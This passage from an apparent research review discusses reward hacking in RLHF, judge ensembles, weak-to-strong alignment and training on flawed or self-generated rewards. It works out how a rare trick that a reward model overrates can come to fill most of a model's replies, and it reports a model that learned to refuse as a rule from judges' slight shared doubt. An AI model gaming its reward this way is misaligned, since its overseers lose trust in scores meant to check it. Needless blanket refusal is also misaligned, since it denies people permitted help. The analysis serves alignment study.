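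High accuracy on a test set doesn't rule it out. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a model's replies uses a trick that the reward model overrates by one point, while all its other replies get the same score. A test set of a thousand comparisons will probably not contain the trick. But by the RLHF formula given at the start, with $\beta$ at 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a trick reply by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The model then uses the trick in 69% of its replies.

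Combining judges helps if the trick raises only a few of their scores. If one judge in ten overrates replies that use it by a point, the average score for those replies rises by 0.1, and the trick stays rare, at about 1 reply in 3,700. If all ten overrate them by a point, the average rises by a point too, and the panel gives no protection. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same distinction mathematically.

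*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports such an effect in models trained on AI judges' scores. The judges shared a doubt that only made them lean one way, but the trained model learned to refuse as a rule. Using a jury of judges didn't prevent this. The formula shows how a slight leaning can have this effect, since a shared difference of just 0.3 points multiplies the odds by 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

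*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial, depending on the scores and also on the model's initial behaviour and the training algorithm. Two reward models with the same PGR could therefore produce very different assistants.

The experiments have had mixed results. The assistant that Wen and colleagues trained with Internal Coherence Maximization shows that such training can work, at least by the standards of the reward model that scored it. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the student is confidently wrong about a comparison while its supervisor is close to 50–50. Across four combinations of supervised and reinforcement learning, these mistakes were most closely associated with how widely the strong model's confidence varied. They call the mistakes "blind-spot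 deception", but the measure doesn't show intent to deceive. They propose the variation as an early warning, though they calculate it from human preference labels, which would be missing or unreliable where people most need the warning.

Le and colleagues tried to improve their reward models' poor performance on unfamiliar data by penalising large departures from the models' pretrained internal activations. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with other approaches. Even so, a Qwen student trained this way on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its weak supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

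In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on flawed rewards. They replaced some of the correct answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often. Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the answers wrong as they did with correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% were wrong, while Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong.

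They then removed the correct answers and rewarded each model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics made lasting gains. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters got better at science at first, but collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output, which maximised agreement. Rewarding models for their own confidence led to collapse in every case.

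A Llama model of similar size could learn from majority votes after finetuning on worked solutions, and it improved more with extra pretraining on mathematical text as well. But Rahman and colleagues kept only the worked solutions that reached the correct answer, so this remedy would be hard to apply to tasks that nobody can check.
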